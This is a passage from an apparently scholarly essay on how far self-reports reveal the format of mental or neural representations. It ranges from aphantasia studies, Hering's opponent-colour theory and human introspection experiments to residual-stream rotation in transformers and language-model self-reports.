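Aphantasia is the reported absence, or near absence, of voluntary visual imagery, and Phillips estimates that it affects between 1% and 4% of the population. Francis Galton noticed it around 1880, when he asked scientists to picture their breakfast table and many said that mental imagery was unknown to them. Researchers now mostly identify it using the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, in which people picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate 16 items on a five-point scale, from no image at all to an image as vivid as normal vision. The questionnaire measures how vivid people say their images are and has no questions about how their brains encode them.

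These reports are a poor guide to performance. In an experiment that Phillips describes, Pounder and colleagues gave people with aphantasia a mental rotation task. These participants' accuracy and response times changed with the angle in the same way as other people's, although those who reported no imagery at all were slower. Shepard and Metzler's participants said they imagined the objects turning, but people who say they have no such experience produce nearly the same results.

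People with aphantasia may have ordinary mental images and just describe them differently. Researchers have looked for measurements that would show a difference in imagery without relying on people's descriptions of it.

*The blind mind* (Keogh and Pearson, 2018) used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different pattern. If one eye sees green stripes and the other sees red, the person usually sees one pattern at a time. Someone who has just imagined the red stripes is more likely to see red first, an effect called priming. Fifteen people with self-reported aphantasia showed almost no priming. *Revisiting the blind mind*, also by Keogh and Pearson, later extended the result to more than 50 people.

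This test still relies on reports, but participants report which pattern they see on a screen, not how vivid an image was. A participant could cheat by naming the colour she had tried to imagine. To check for this, some versions of the test include fake trials, in which both eyes see a pattern that is half red and half green. People with aphantasia may also not all lack priming. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, note that a surprising number of people who report no imagery show significant priming.

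Pupil size is harder to fake than a self-report. In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, Kay and colleagues (2022) compared 18 people with aphantasia with 42 psychology students. On each trial, participants looked at bright or dark triangles for five seconds. After an eight-second pause, which let any afterimage fade, they imagined the triangles while looking at a plain grey screen. The students' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. People with aphantasia showed no significant difference, although their pupils reacted normally to real brightness.

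Kay and colleagues also checked whether the participants with aphantasia were trying. Mental effort widens the pupils, and theirs were wider when they had to imagine four triangles than when they had to imagine one, so they were probably making an effort. The evidence that their pupils didn't respond to imagined brightness is moderate. The data were about three times as likely if their pupils didn't respond as if they did. The group with aphantasia was small and on average 16 years older than the students, but a direct comparison that adjusted for age still found a difference between the groups.

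When a student rated one of her mental images as more vivid than another, her pupils usually responded more strongly to it. But students who gave higher ratings on average did not have larger pupil responses, and neither did those who scored higher on the questionnaire. People seem to be able to compare their own images with each other but to lack a common scale for comparing them with other people's.

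In the third experiment, described in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used fMRI to scan people while they looked at coloured striped patterns or tried to imagine them. Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*, reports that 14 participants had aphantasia and 18 had typical imagery. Those with aphantasia rated their images at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Yet a program could use activity in their primary visual cortex to identify which pattern they were trying to imagine, as accurately as it could for participants with typical imagery.

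The activity differed between the two groups, however. A program could cross-decode between seeing and imagining in people with typical imagery, but not in people with aphantasia. The left half of the brain normally handles the right half of the visual field, and this held when typical imagers imagined something on the right. In people with aphantasia, the response was stronger on the same side as the imagined pattern. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, adds that they had more activity in areas associated with language and hearing. Dolan also notes that the researchers did not track eye movements, which could have influenced the signals.

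### Competing explanations

Nanay explains some cases of aphantasia as unconscious imagery. Nanay defines mental imagery as a perceptual representation that sensory input does not trigger directly, and which may or may not be conscious. People can perceive things unconsciously, so Nanay sees no reason why they couldn't have unconscious images too.

In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia use mental images without being aware of them, which would explain their normal performance on rotation tasks. They compare this to blindsight, in which people say they cannot see certain things but can often answer questions about them correctly when they have to choose. Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, dispute the comparison because people with blindsight often feel that they are guessing,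 while people with aphantasia often say that they just know the answer.

If the images are there, it is puzzling that they don't affect pupils or binocular rivalry. Michel and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't follow the instruction to form an image, since it may have seemed impossible to them. Phillips objects that Kay and colleagues' participants were evidently trying. He also cites an experiment in which people with aphantasia read frightening stories. They showed almost none of the sweating that the stories caused in other people, though they did sweat in response to frightening pictures. They had read the stories closely enough to summarise them, and nobody had asked them to imagine anything.

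The failure of cross-decoding is another problem for unconscious imagery. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, argue that activity which doesn't resemble perception should not count as imagery, conscious or not. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, reasons that people with aphantasia must represent something different from what they see, or represent it in a different format, or both. She thinks new data is needed to settle which of these is true.

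If the format were different, two people asked to imagine the same stripes would encode them differently and also give different reports. But failed cross-decoding is weak evidence about format. The program relies on a particular pattern of activity in particular places, so it might fail simply because the activity is on the other side of the brain. It might also fail because the participants are representing only the angle of the stripes, or the words "red" and "horizontal". The language activity is consistent with their using words, although verbal strategies probably don't explain everything people with aphantasia can do. Phillips describes a memory experiment that showed striped patches for only a quarter of a second, to prevent people from putting them into words, and people with aphantasia remembered the angles about as well as everyone else.

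The reports may be wrong because some people introspect badly, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested, or simply because they use the rating scale in unusual ways. Michel and colleagues consider introspective error unlikely, because people with aphantasia are otherwise sensible and many lack only visual imagery. Phillips, who has aphantasia, can easily imagine sounds, and it would be odd if he could introspect accurately on imagined sounds but not on imagined sights. The rivalry and pupil results also make it unlikely that people differ only in how they describe their imagery.

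Phillips proposes instead that most people with aphantasia correctly report lacking one kind of imagery but have another kind that the questionnaire doesn't measure. He distinguishes visual-object imagery, which includes colour and brightness, from spatial imagery, which represents shapes and positions more abstractly. A person with only spatial imagery would rotate imagined objects normally, but her pupils wouldn't respond to imagined brightness and imagined red stripes wouldn't affect what she saw. On questionnaires specifically about spatial imagery, people with aphantasia score at least as high as others. In another study he cites, people's answers to questions about imagining and turning a particular shape predicted how well they did at mental rotation, but their general vividness scores did not.

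This explanation covers the results better than the others, and under it people are fairly reliable when the question is specific enough. It could also explain Chang and colleagues' findings if the participants were imagining the direction of the stripes without their colour or brightness. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, by Weber and colleagues (2024), also fits this explanation. They reconstructed remembered images from early visual cortex equally well in strong and weak imagers, and the quality of the signal matched how precisely people remembered, even in people who reported no imagery.

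### What the reports reveal about encoding

Of the four grades of report, the evidence best supports reports of content. People can say what they are imagining, and people with aphantasia can often say which features their thoughts leave out. The evidence also gives some support to reports of strength, since the students could tell which of their own images were more vivid, and their ratings tracked an involuntary response of their pupils. But the students did not know their pupils were responding, and a vividness rating contains no information about where in the brain an image is located.

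Reports of the coding scheme have no comparable support. A neuroscientist can predict from the report "I see nothing" that cross-decoding will probably fail. But a person can say this without knowing whether there is a decodable pattern in her visual cortex, which side of her brain is more active, or whether the pattern resembles the one she has when she sees. Her report correlates with a difference in processing, as slurred speech correlates with blood alcohol, but it doesn't describe that difference.

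Even the correlation may have little to do with format, because two people told to imagine the same red stripes may represent different contents. If Phillips is correct, one of them represents red stripes and the other represents only a direction, and their reports differ for that reason.

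## Human reports about colour, arithmetic and choice

People may have learned the coding scheme for colour vision from their own experience. The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering noticed that orange looks partly red and partly yellow, and purple looks partly red and partly blue, but no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. He concluded that the visual system encodes colours using pairs of opposites: red against green, yellow against blue, and white against black.

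Hering had little evidence besides how colours look. As *From pictures to reality* points out, his theory didn't depend on facts about wavelengths or pigments, and scientists did not yet know that nerve cells can inhibit one another. If he was right, he learned something about the brain's code from that evidence, long before anyone could have measured the code.

### Hering's inference

If the brain recorded redness and greenness with two independent signals, both could be strong at once, and we would expect some lights to look reddish green, just as some look reddish blue. If it instead used a single signal that rose for red and fell for green, nothing could look reddish green, because the signal can't be above and below its resting level at the same time.

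The eye has three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. Let L, M and S be the responses of the cones most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. In the traditional modern version of Hering's theory, the brain computes two differences:

red–green signal = L − M

yellow–blue signal = (L + M) − S

A light looks reddish when the first signal is positive, greenish when it is negative, and neither when it is zero. In a passage quoted in *Geometry of color perception. Part 2*, Krantz says that as someone adds more and more green light to a reddish light, the redness fades and disappears, and then the light begins to look green. At the point where it looks neither reddish nor greenish, it may look yellowish, bluish or colourless.

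In the 1950s, Hurvich and Jameson used this effect to measure the supposed signals. In their hue cancellation experiments, a viewer added green light to a reddish light until the redness was gone, and the amount of green needed measured how red the light had looked. Physiologists also found opponent cells, which some colours excite and others inhibit. *Spaces in the Brain* cites support for the theory from studies of primates, fish and bees.

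But the viewers reported only content, namely how lights looked. Hering inferred a code from these reports by assuming that we never see reddish green because the code cannot represent it. Other codes would lead to the same reports. For example, the brain might have separate red and green signals that suppress each other. A viewer could not distinguish this from a single signal that rises and falls, because the colours would look the same to her either way.

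Hue cancellation has a similar weakness, and *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* challenges its use as evidence for opponent coding. Two artificial visual systems could start from the same three cone responses, with one computing L − M and the other keeping the responses separate. If both can recognise when a light is neither reddish nor greenish, they will add the same amount of green to cancel a reddish light, even though they encode colour differently.

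### Opponent cells and pure hues

The cells don't match Hering's pairs very well. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* explains that a pure, or unique, hue contains no trace of any other, such as a blue that is neither greenish nor reddish. On Hering's theory, one signal should run from pure red to pure green. But when only the L − M signal changes, the colour goes from a pinkish red to a bluish green. When only the S cones' response changes, it goes roughly from violet to a yellowish green. The brain would have to combine the two signals later to pick out pure green.

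Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022) also challenged the psychological side of the theory in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*. In 2023 they reviewed the wider evidence and rejected the theory's two main claims: that people must describe every colour by how reddish or greenish, yellowish or bluish, and blackish or whitish it looks, and that three innate brain mechanisms encode these qualities. They accept that the retina contains opponent cells, but they think these cells efficiently encode information about the spectrum of light and don't explain why some hues look pure.

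Afterimages are another problem. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* compared the afterimages people see with the predictions of several models, including one based on Hering's opposites, and concluded that afterimages aren't opponent.

Hering's theory still has supporters. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* argues from correlations between cone sensitivities and colour judgments that the pure hues have a physiological basis, though it appeared before Conway and colleagues' work. *From pictures to reality* treats the theory as confirmed, and notes that the colour spaces that best model human colour experience are based wholly or partly on it. This is good evidence that Hering described the appearance of colours well, but a colour space can predict people's judgments without matching any cells. A supporter could also reply that people in different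 cultures might see colours alike but describe them differently, and that cells with Hering's axes may exist but not have been found yet. The second possibility remains open, since *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance* (Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural mechanisms behind colour appearance as not fully understood.

Hering was right that the visual system compares signals by subtracting one from another, but wrong about which signals, at least in the cells that researchers understand best. Even the correct part was a theory about why colours look the way they do. Someone who says "I can't imagine a reddish green" has given Hering evidence, but she hasn't reported that her brain subtracts anything.

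### Asking people for their reasons

Many psychologists have doubted that people can even describe their own mental processes. As with mental rotation, an accurate report of the steps could still fail to reveal the format. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought it obvious that people can't report format, and wrote that it would be absurd to ask someone whether he stores the meanings of animal names in a tree-like hierarchy. They wanted to know whether people can say what influenced their judgments.

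In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

The most informative experiment was by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long application from someone who wanted to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details:

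- whether the application described her as physically attractive
- whether it described her academic record as superb
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then rated how much each detail had influenced each judgment. The experimenters could work out each detail's actual average effect by comparing readers who saw different versions.

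They also recruited observers, who never saw the application. Each observer only answered questions such as how much she would like someone if she knew the person was attractive.

The readers identified what influenced their judgments of intelligence very accurately. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real influences, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the observers did slightly better, at 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports had little relation to the real influences, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The observers were about as inaccurate, and the two groups gave very similar answers.

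Nisbett and Wilson concluded that readers and observers had both relied on common beliefs about causes, such as the belief that a superb academic record makes someone seem intelligent. When such a belief happened to be correct, the reader's report was correct too. They therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a test of privileged access, and researchers now use similar comparisons with language models.

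Each correlation in the experiment is based on only five details, so one unusual result could change it a lot. Each woman also read only one version of the application. To know how the coffee spill affected her liking for the applicant, she would have had to know how much she would have liked the applicant without it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies don't prove that people could never report such influences accurately. People might do better if an experimenter interrupted them at the right moment or told them in advance to pay attention to their thinking.

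They also explained why people might overestimate their access to their own processes. An acquaintance of theirs said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This was probably a true report of an intermediate thought, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname or how his brain stores names.

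### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a reason that couldn't be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

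Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even when Johansson and colleagues counted what participants said in interviews afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants noticed swaps between quite different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Their explanations of choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real ones. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair.

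The same thing happens with food. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas and secretly switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation can be a confabulation, but not that people have no access to their real reasons. Someone holding the wrong photograph may describe the face in front of her without trying to remember what she thought a few seconds earlier. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling. Participants may also have had only weak reasons to begin with. *People confabulate with high confidence* tries to reconcile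 choice blindness with evidence of accurate introspection, and links confabulation to decisions with weak internal support.

### When people can describe their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on when and how researchers ask. They assumed that people can directly report only the information they are attending to, which is held briefly in short-term memory. People can also retrieve some earlier thoughts from long-term memory, but less reliably. When the information isn't in memory, they often guess.

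An adult who adds 3 and 4 may be aware of the two numbers and the answer, but of nothing in between. If she multiplies 17 by 45, she probably attends to intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 times 45, and she can say them aloud as she works. Ericsson and Simon didn't expect reports to cover simple automatic steps, let alone the activity of neurons. They also thought practice makes a process faster and harder to report, because its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory.

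Under good conditions, what people say can match what they do very closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people said where they would put each card before placing it. They put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon argued that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from poor conditions for reporting. They said researchers had often questioned people too late, asked them to compare themselves with others, or asked questions they could answer without remembering anything. This is a good reply to the claim that people have no access to their thinking. But Nisbett and Wilson's results are still a serious warning, because people often explain themselves under these conditions in ordinary life.

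Even a good report of steps can leave out the format. Ericsson and Simon noted that when a thought isn't already in words, the speaker has to translate it into words. The woman multiplying 17 by 45 may have pictured the digits of 315 or heard the words in her head, and either way she would say "three hundred and fifteen".

### Retrieval or counting

Researchers can also check reports of arithmetic strategies against response times. In *Give or Take*, adults said they had remembered the answer to about 63% of additions and had counted for about 24%. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* tested 106 Dutch children and found their reports largely consistent with known patterns in speed, accuracy and errors. In *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, people's ratings of their strategies were the best predictor of how well they did.

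However, the wording of the instructions can change how often people report remembering the answer. *Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001) examined the dangers and promise of using such reports. If an experimenter suggests that most people count, a participant might say that she counted when she didn't. She might also start counting because of the suggestion. Her report would then be accurate, but the experimenter would have changed the strategy he was trying to measure. Response times can help to distinguish these cases, since a real switch to counting should make her slower.

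Response times have also raised doubts about the most common report, "I just remembered it". *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes a classic study by Groen and Parkman. First graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit added to the smaller number, as when 6 + 2 became 6 + 3, suggesting that they counted up from the larger number. For adults the increase was only about 20 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman concluded that adults remember the answers.

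*On the problem-size effect in small additions* challenged this conclusion. The study timed 91 adults on sums of numbers from 1 to 4, and their response times rose steadily with the size of both numbers. The adults may have been counting very quickly and automatically. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, asked why people would mistake such counting for remembering. Ericsson and Simon's account suggests that if the intermediate numbers never reach short-term memory, the answer would seem to appear without any steps before it.

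The dispute continues. Chen and Campbell defended the view that adults remember the answers. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that Chen and Campbell had reached some of their conclusions by leaving out relevant problems. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* found that one brain region's response to the size of very small sums grows with age. This fits automatic counting, although most children over 10 say they remember the answers.

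If the counting theory is correct, the adults might be moving along something like a number line, or running through the words "one, two, three". *On the problem-size effect in small additions* mentions both possibilities, and either could make response times rise steadily. An adult who somehow noticed the process and said "I counted" would be right in both cases, but her report wouldn't reveal which format her brain uses.

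Some researchers ask people a question that seems to be about format. In *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation*, people rated how much they usually verbalise or visualise when they calculate, and scanners recorded their brain activity during arithmetic. Such ratings may reflect what people experience, but Machery's argument about inner speech applies to them too.

### Reporting what mattered in a choice

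*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can report accurately on their choices. In the first two experiments, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices.

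The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first experiment, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 in a third, where people chose between real films. About half of the participants in the home experiments relied on a single attribute, which made their reports easy to get right. The average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 after excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

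Morris and colleagues also included a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's control. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned more for describing that person's weights more accurately. For homes, the participants' own reports still explained about twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did, and for films about five times as much. Participants may have already known their own tastes, without introspecting on the choices they had just made. But observers demographically similar to the participant were no more accurate than other observers, so beliefs shared within a demographic group probably don't explain the advantage.

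People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, such as weighing everything together or using a particular shortcut, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

These results fit Ericsson and Simon's account fairly well. The attributes were visible on the screen, the questions came soon after the choices, and the experimenters had told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. People shown stockings on a table or secretly swapped faces have much less reason to attend to the right thing. Morris and colleagues' findings are therefore strong evidence against the view that people never know why they choose, but they don't show how often people know in less controlled settings.

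If a woman says that size mattered twice as much as the kitchen when she chose a home, she is reporting how strongly the two features affected her choice, not a property of the vehicle, such as how strongly any neurons fired. Her brain might store the preference in the strength of connections between neurons, or as something like the sentence "size matters most". Either format could lead her to choose the same homes and give the same accurate report. The fitted weights can't be used to distinguish between the formats either, because Morris and colleagues calculated those weights from her choices. To do that, researchers would need a theory of how the formats' effects differ, and a test for those differences.

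## Why differently encoded models can give identical reports

When two formats would lead people to give the same report, researchers can still hope that the formats would lead to different errors or response times. In language models, some differences in encoding have no effect on behaviour. An engineer can rewrite a transformer so that nearly every number in its residual stream changes but its output for every prompt stays the same. Self-reports are outputs, so the original and the rewritten model would describe themselves in the same words.

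### Rotating the residual stream

Imagine a tiny network whose residual stream has only two numbers, so that each activation is a point on a flat sheet. Suppose the activation for Tuesday is (3, 4). A later part of the network reads it using the weights (2, 1), by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10

Now give the sheet a quarter turn anticlockwise, which moves the activation to (−4, 3). If the weights stayed at (2, 1), the result would be −5 and the network would behave differently. But if we turn the weights as well, they become (−1, 2), and the result is the same as before:

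(−4) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 10

The parts that write to the stream must be turned in the same way. If a layer originally added (1, 0) to the activation, the turned version has to add (0, 1). The reading weights then give 12 in both networks.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved in *SliceGPT* (2024) that this works for a whole transformer. They wanted to make models smaller, and rotating the stream first let them delete parts of it with less damage. Instead of the quarter turn, they used an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a space of any number of dimensions without stretching it. Its transpose, Qᵀ, reverses this, so QQᵀ = I, the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

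Normalisation complicates the proof. Before a layer reads an activation, RMS normalisation divides it by its length, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the point (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Turning a point doesn't change its length, so turning it before or after this division gives the same result. However, most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain, and gains depend on the choice of coordinates.

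The solution is to fold the gains into the weights that come next. If the gains are (2, 1), they turn (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.8), and applying the weights (2, 1) gives 3.2. Changing the weights to (4, 1) and removing the gains also gives 3.2, and we can then rotate the new weights freely. Some models use an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction affects one direction differently from all others, so an arbitrary rotation would interfere with it. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the weights too.

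Let X be the residual stream, with one row for each text position, and let N stand for normalisation without gains. The rotated network uses these weights:

- embedding, which turns tokens into activations: W_embd Q
- reading from the stream: Qᵀ W_in
- writing to the stream: W_out Q
- final scores: Qᵀ W_head

Any constant that a layer adds to the stream also has to be rotated by Q. We can now follow both networks through a prompt:

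| Step | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the tokens | X | XQ |
| Normalise | N(X) | N(XQ) = N(X)Q |
| Read from the stream | N(X)W_in | N(X)QQᵀW_in = N(X)W_in |
| Compute and write the result | Z | ZQ |
| Add it to the stream | X + Z | XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q |
| Score the next token | N(X)W_head | N(X)QQᵀW_head = N(X)W_head |

The middle four steps repeat for every attention and feed-forward layer. Each layer receives the same numbers in both networks, so its calculation gives the same result, however complicated it is. The final scores are therefore the same. With the same settings and random draws, the sampling program picks the same token for both networks, so they continue from the same text and every later token also matches.

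*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied this rotation to Meta's Llama-2 models to make their numbers easier to store at low precision. In the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, a few activation values were much larger than the rest before the rotation, but none were afterward. If both versions reported that a few of their activation values were unusually large, only the original would be right.

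The outputs match exactly only if the arithmetic is precise enough. Rounding could occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, but there is no reason why this would produce a correct description of the coordinates.

Some changes of scale also leave a model's outputs unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of doubling one of the two matrices that attention multiplies together and halving the other. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) points out that for any transformer there is another that computes the same function but has a residual stream of a different size at each layer. Mazaheri therefore rejects measurements that would shift under "a change the model cannot detect". This affects reports of strength as well as exact coordinates. A model's outputs couldn't show that its Tuesday signal has a length of 5 and not 50,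 although they might still show that the signal is large compared with the rest of the activation.

Separately trained models may already differ by approximately a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared small transformers trained independently and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. Multiplying by a single matrix carried directions for particular features from one model to another. Such models are not exactly equivalent, but the finding suggests that models can behave very similarly while using completely different coordinates.

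### From coordinates to coding schemes

A rotation preserves all distances and angles. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, they will still be on a circle in the same order after the rotation. So the proof covers reports of exact coordinates, but reports of the coding scheme need a separate argument, based on later layers' ability to compensate for a change in the code.

Suppose one network places the seven days on a circle and scores each possible answer by how close it is to the right point. A second network gives each day its own separate code and looks up the scores in a table of 49 numbers copied from the first network. The two networks produce identical scores for every day, so nothing in the scores could lead them to give different reports, even though a report of a circle would be true only of the first.

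Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind exists in simple networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. These networks compute W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but it can rotate, stretch or skew the hidden representation. Using a fuller description of the possible solutions, they showed that the hidden representation can take almost any shape. In one example, a network learned where items belonged in a hierarchy, and its hidden representations of those items formed the outline of an elephant.

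Braun and colleagues also tried this with a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. This result is weaker than an exact match because the scores behind the labels could have changed. But when they used only changes that preserved the outputs exactly, they could still disrupt the pattern of similarities among the hidden representations.

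*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred one network by repeatedly choosing images they liked, and Kumar and colleagues trained the other to copy its output. In the bred network, the neurons' responses were symmetrical from an early layer, as if it stored one half of the skull and used it twice. The trained network had no such symmetry until its final layer.

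Kumar and colleagues checked whether a rotation was hiding the symmetry in the trained network, and still didn't find it. They then changed individual weights in both networks. Some changes to the bred network made the skull wink or altered the height of its mouth, while changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Someone who saw only the two original pictures could not have told which network had which code.

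These examples come from networks much simpler than a language model, and nobody has shown that any coding scheme could replace any other in a transformer of the same size. Identical outputs also limit how the codes can differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proved that if two language models give the same scores for every input, their representations just before the final scores differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the scores include constants. Such a map could squash a circle into an ellipse, but it couldn't turn seven points on a circle into seven independent directions.

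The theorem assumes that the two representations have the same number of dimensions and that both models use all of them. It doesn't apply to the network with the table, which ignores five of the seven directions that its codes occupy. It also doesn't apply to earlier layers, where nonlinear steps can undo more complicated changes.

Braun and colleagues also found that in the networks least sensitive to small random changes in their weights, the task completely determined the hidden representations, apart from a rotation or reflection. If training favours such networks, real models may use only a few of the possible coding schemes. An outside observer could then predict a model's scheme from its task, so the model could name it correctly without privileged access.

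### What happens to content

After a rotation changes its coordinates from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), the activation for Tuesday still seems to be about Tuesday. Functional theories of content can explain this because they hold that what a state represents depends on its causes and effects. In both networks, the same prompts produce the Tuesday activation, and it leads to the same answers.

Lee and Kondor make a similar point about probes, which are simple programs that researchers train to detect a property in a network's activations. If a probe can detect Tuesday in the original network, researchers can convert it into one that gives exactly the same result for the rotated network. In the small example, this means replacing the weights (2, 1) with (−1, 2).

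So if the original model correctly reports that it is thinking about Tuesday, the rotated model's identical report is also correct. But a correct report that its first coordinate is 3 would become false after the rotation. Reports of content are more likely than reports of format to stay true, because changes that preserve a model's words also tend to preserve the content.

But some changes preserve the outputs without preserving all of the content. A rotation pairs each state of one network with a state of the other that has the same causes and effects. The two skull networks can't be paired this way. The bred network may have a state that represents the mouth, while the trained network has only states that each affect several parts of the face. Philosophers who hold that representations work by resembling what they represent would see a further problem with the elephant code, because the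 distances between its points no longer match the relations among the items.

### How much the argument rules out

The argument shows that no report can distinguish a model from an exact equivalent with a different encoding, but a model might still report its format reliably. Likewise, a kitchen thermometer that reads 60 degrees could be working correctly in 60-degree soup or reading 20 degrees too low in 80-degree soup. We still trust it if such faults are rare and its readings normally rise and fall with the temperature.

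Similarly, suppose that models which encode the weekdays on a circle usually report a circle, and models which use separate codes usually report separate codes. These reports would be good evidence of how trained models encode the weekdays, even though an engineer could build an exception. In the earlier notation, I(R; F | C, X) is zero if the encoding F varies only among exact equivalents, but it may be positive across the models that companies train.

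The argument also applies only when the rest of the network compensates for the change. In the small example, turning the activation but not the weights lowered the result from 10 to −5. So an activation's coordinates matter within a given network, and changing them could affect what the model reports. Concept injection relies on this by adding a vector to a model's activations without changing its weights.

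A trained model's coordinates are also not completely arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that some coordinates of the residual stream are special in trained models, although the mathematics of transformers suggests that none should be. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training method that adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains the network, and then reverses the rotation. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

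Two equivalent models can therefore diverge if training continues. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 123.8 million parameters. When training restarted, the model's predictions were almost as good as before, but by the end its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered copy. The self-reports of two such models could also diverge. That alone wouldn't make either report correct, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own encoding.

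We would need a reason to believe that a model's statements depend on how it encodes information, just as we need a reason to believe that a thermometer responds to heat. Whether we have one depends on how the model arrived at those statements.

### Four routes to a true statement about format

A model could make a true statement about the format of its representations by repeating its training text, by inferring the format from its own output, by running interpretability tools on its own weights, or through a causal link inside the network between the format and the statement.

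A model may report that it encodes weekdays in a circle only because its training text describes such codes, and it would give the same report whatever its own code was. If most models use a circle, the report will still usually be true.

A model can infer a fact about itself from its output, as Gemini did when judging its own temperature. The sampling program applies the temperature only after the network has produced its scores, so the network has no direct access to the value. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, its answers usually stated that it had none, and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence.

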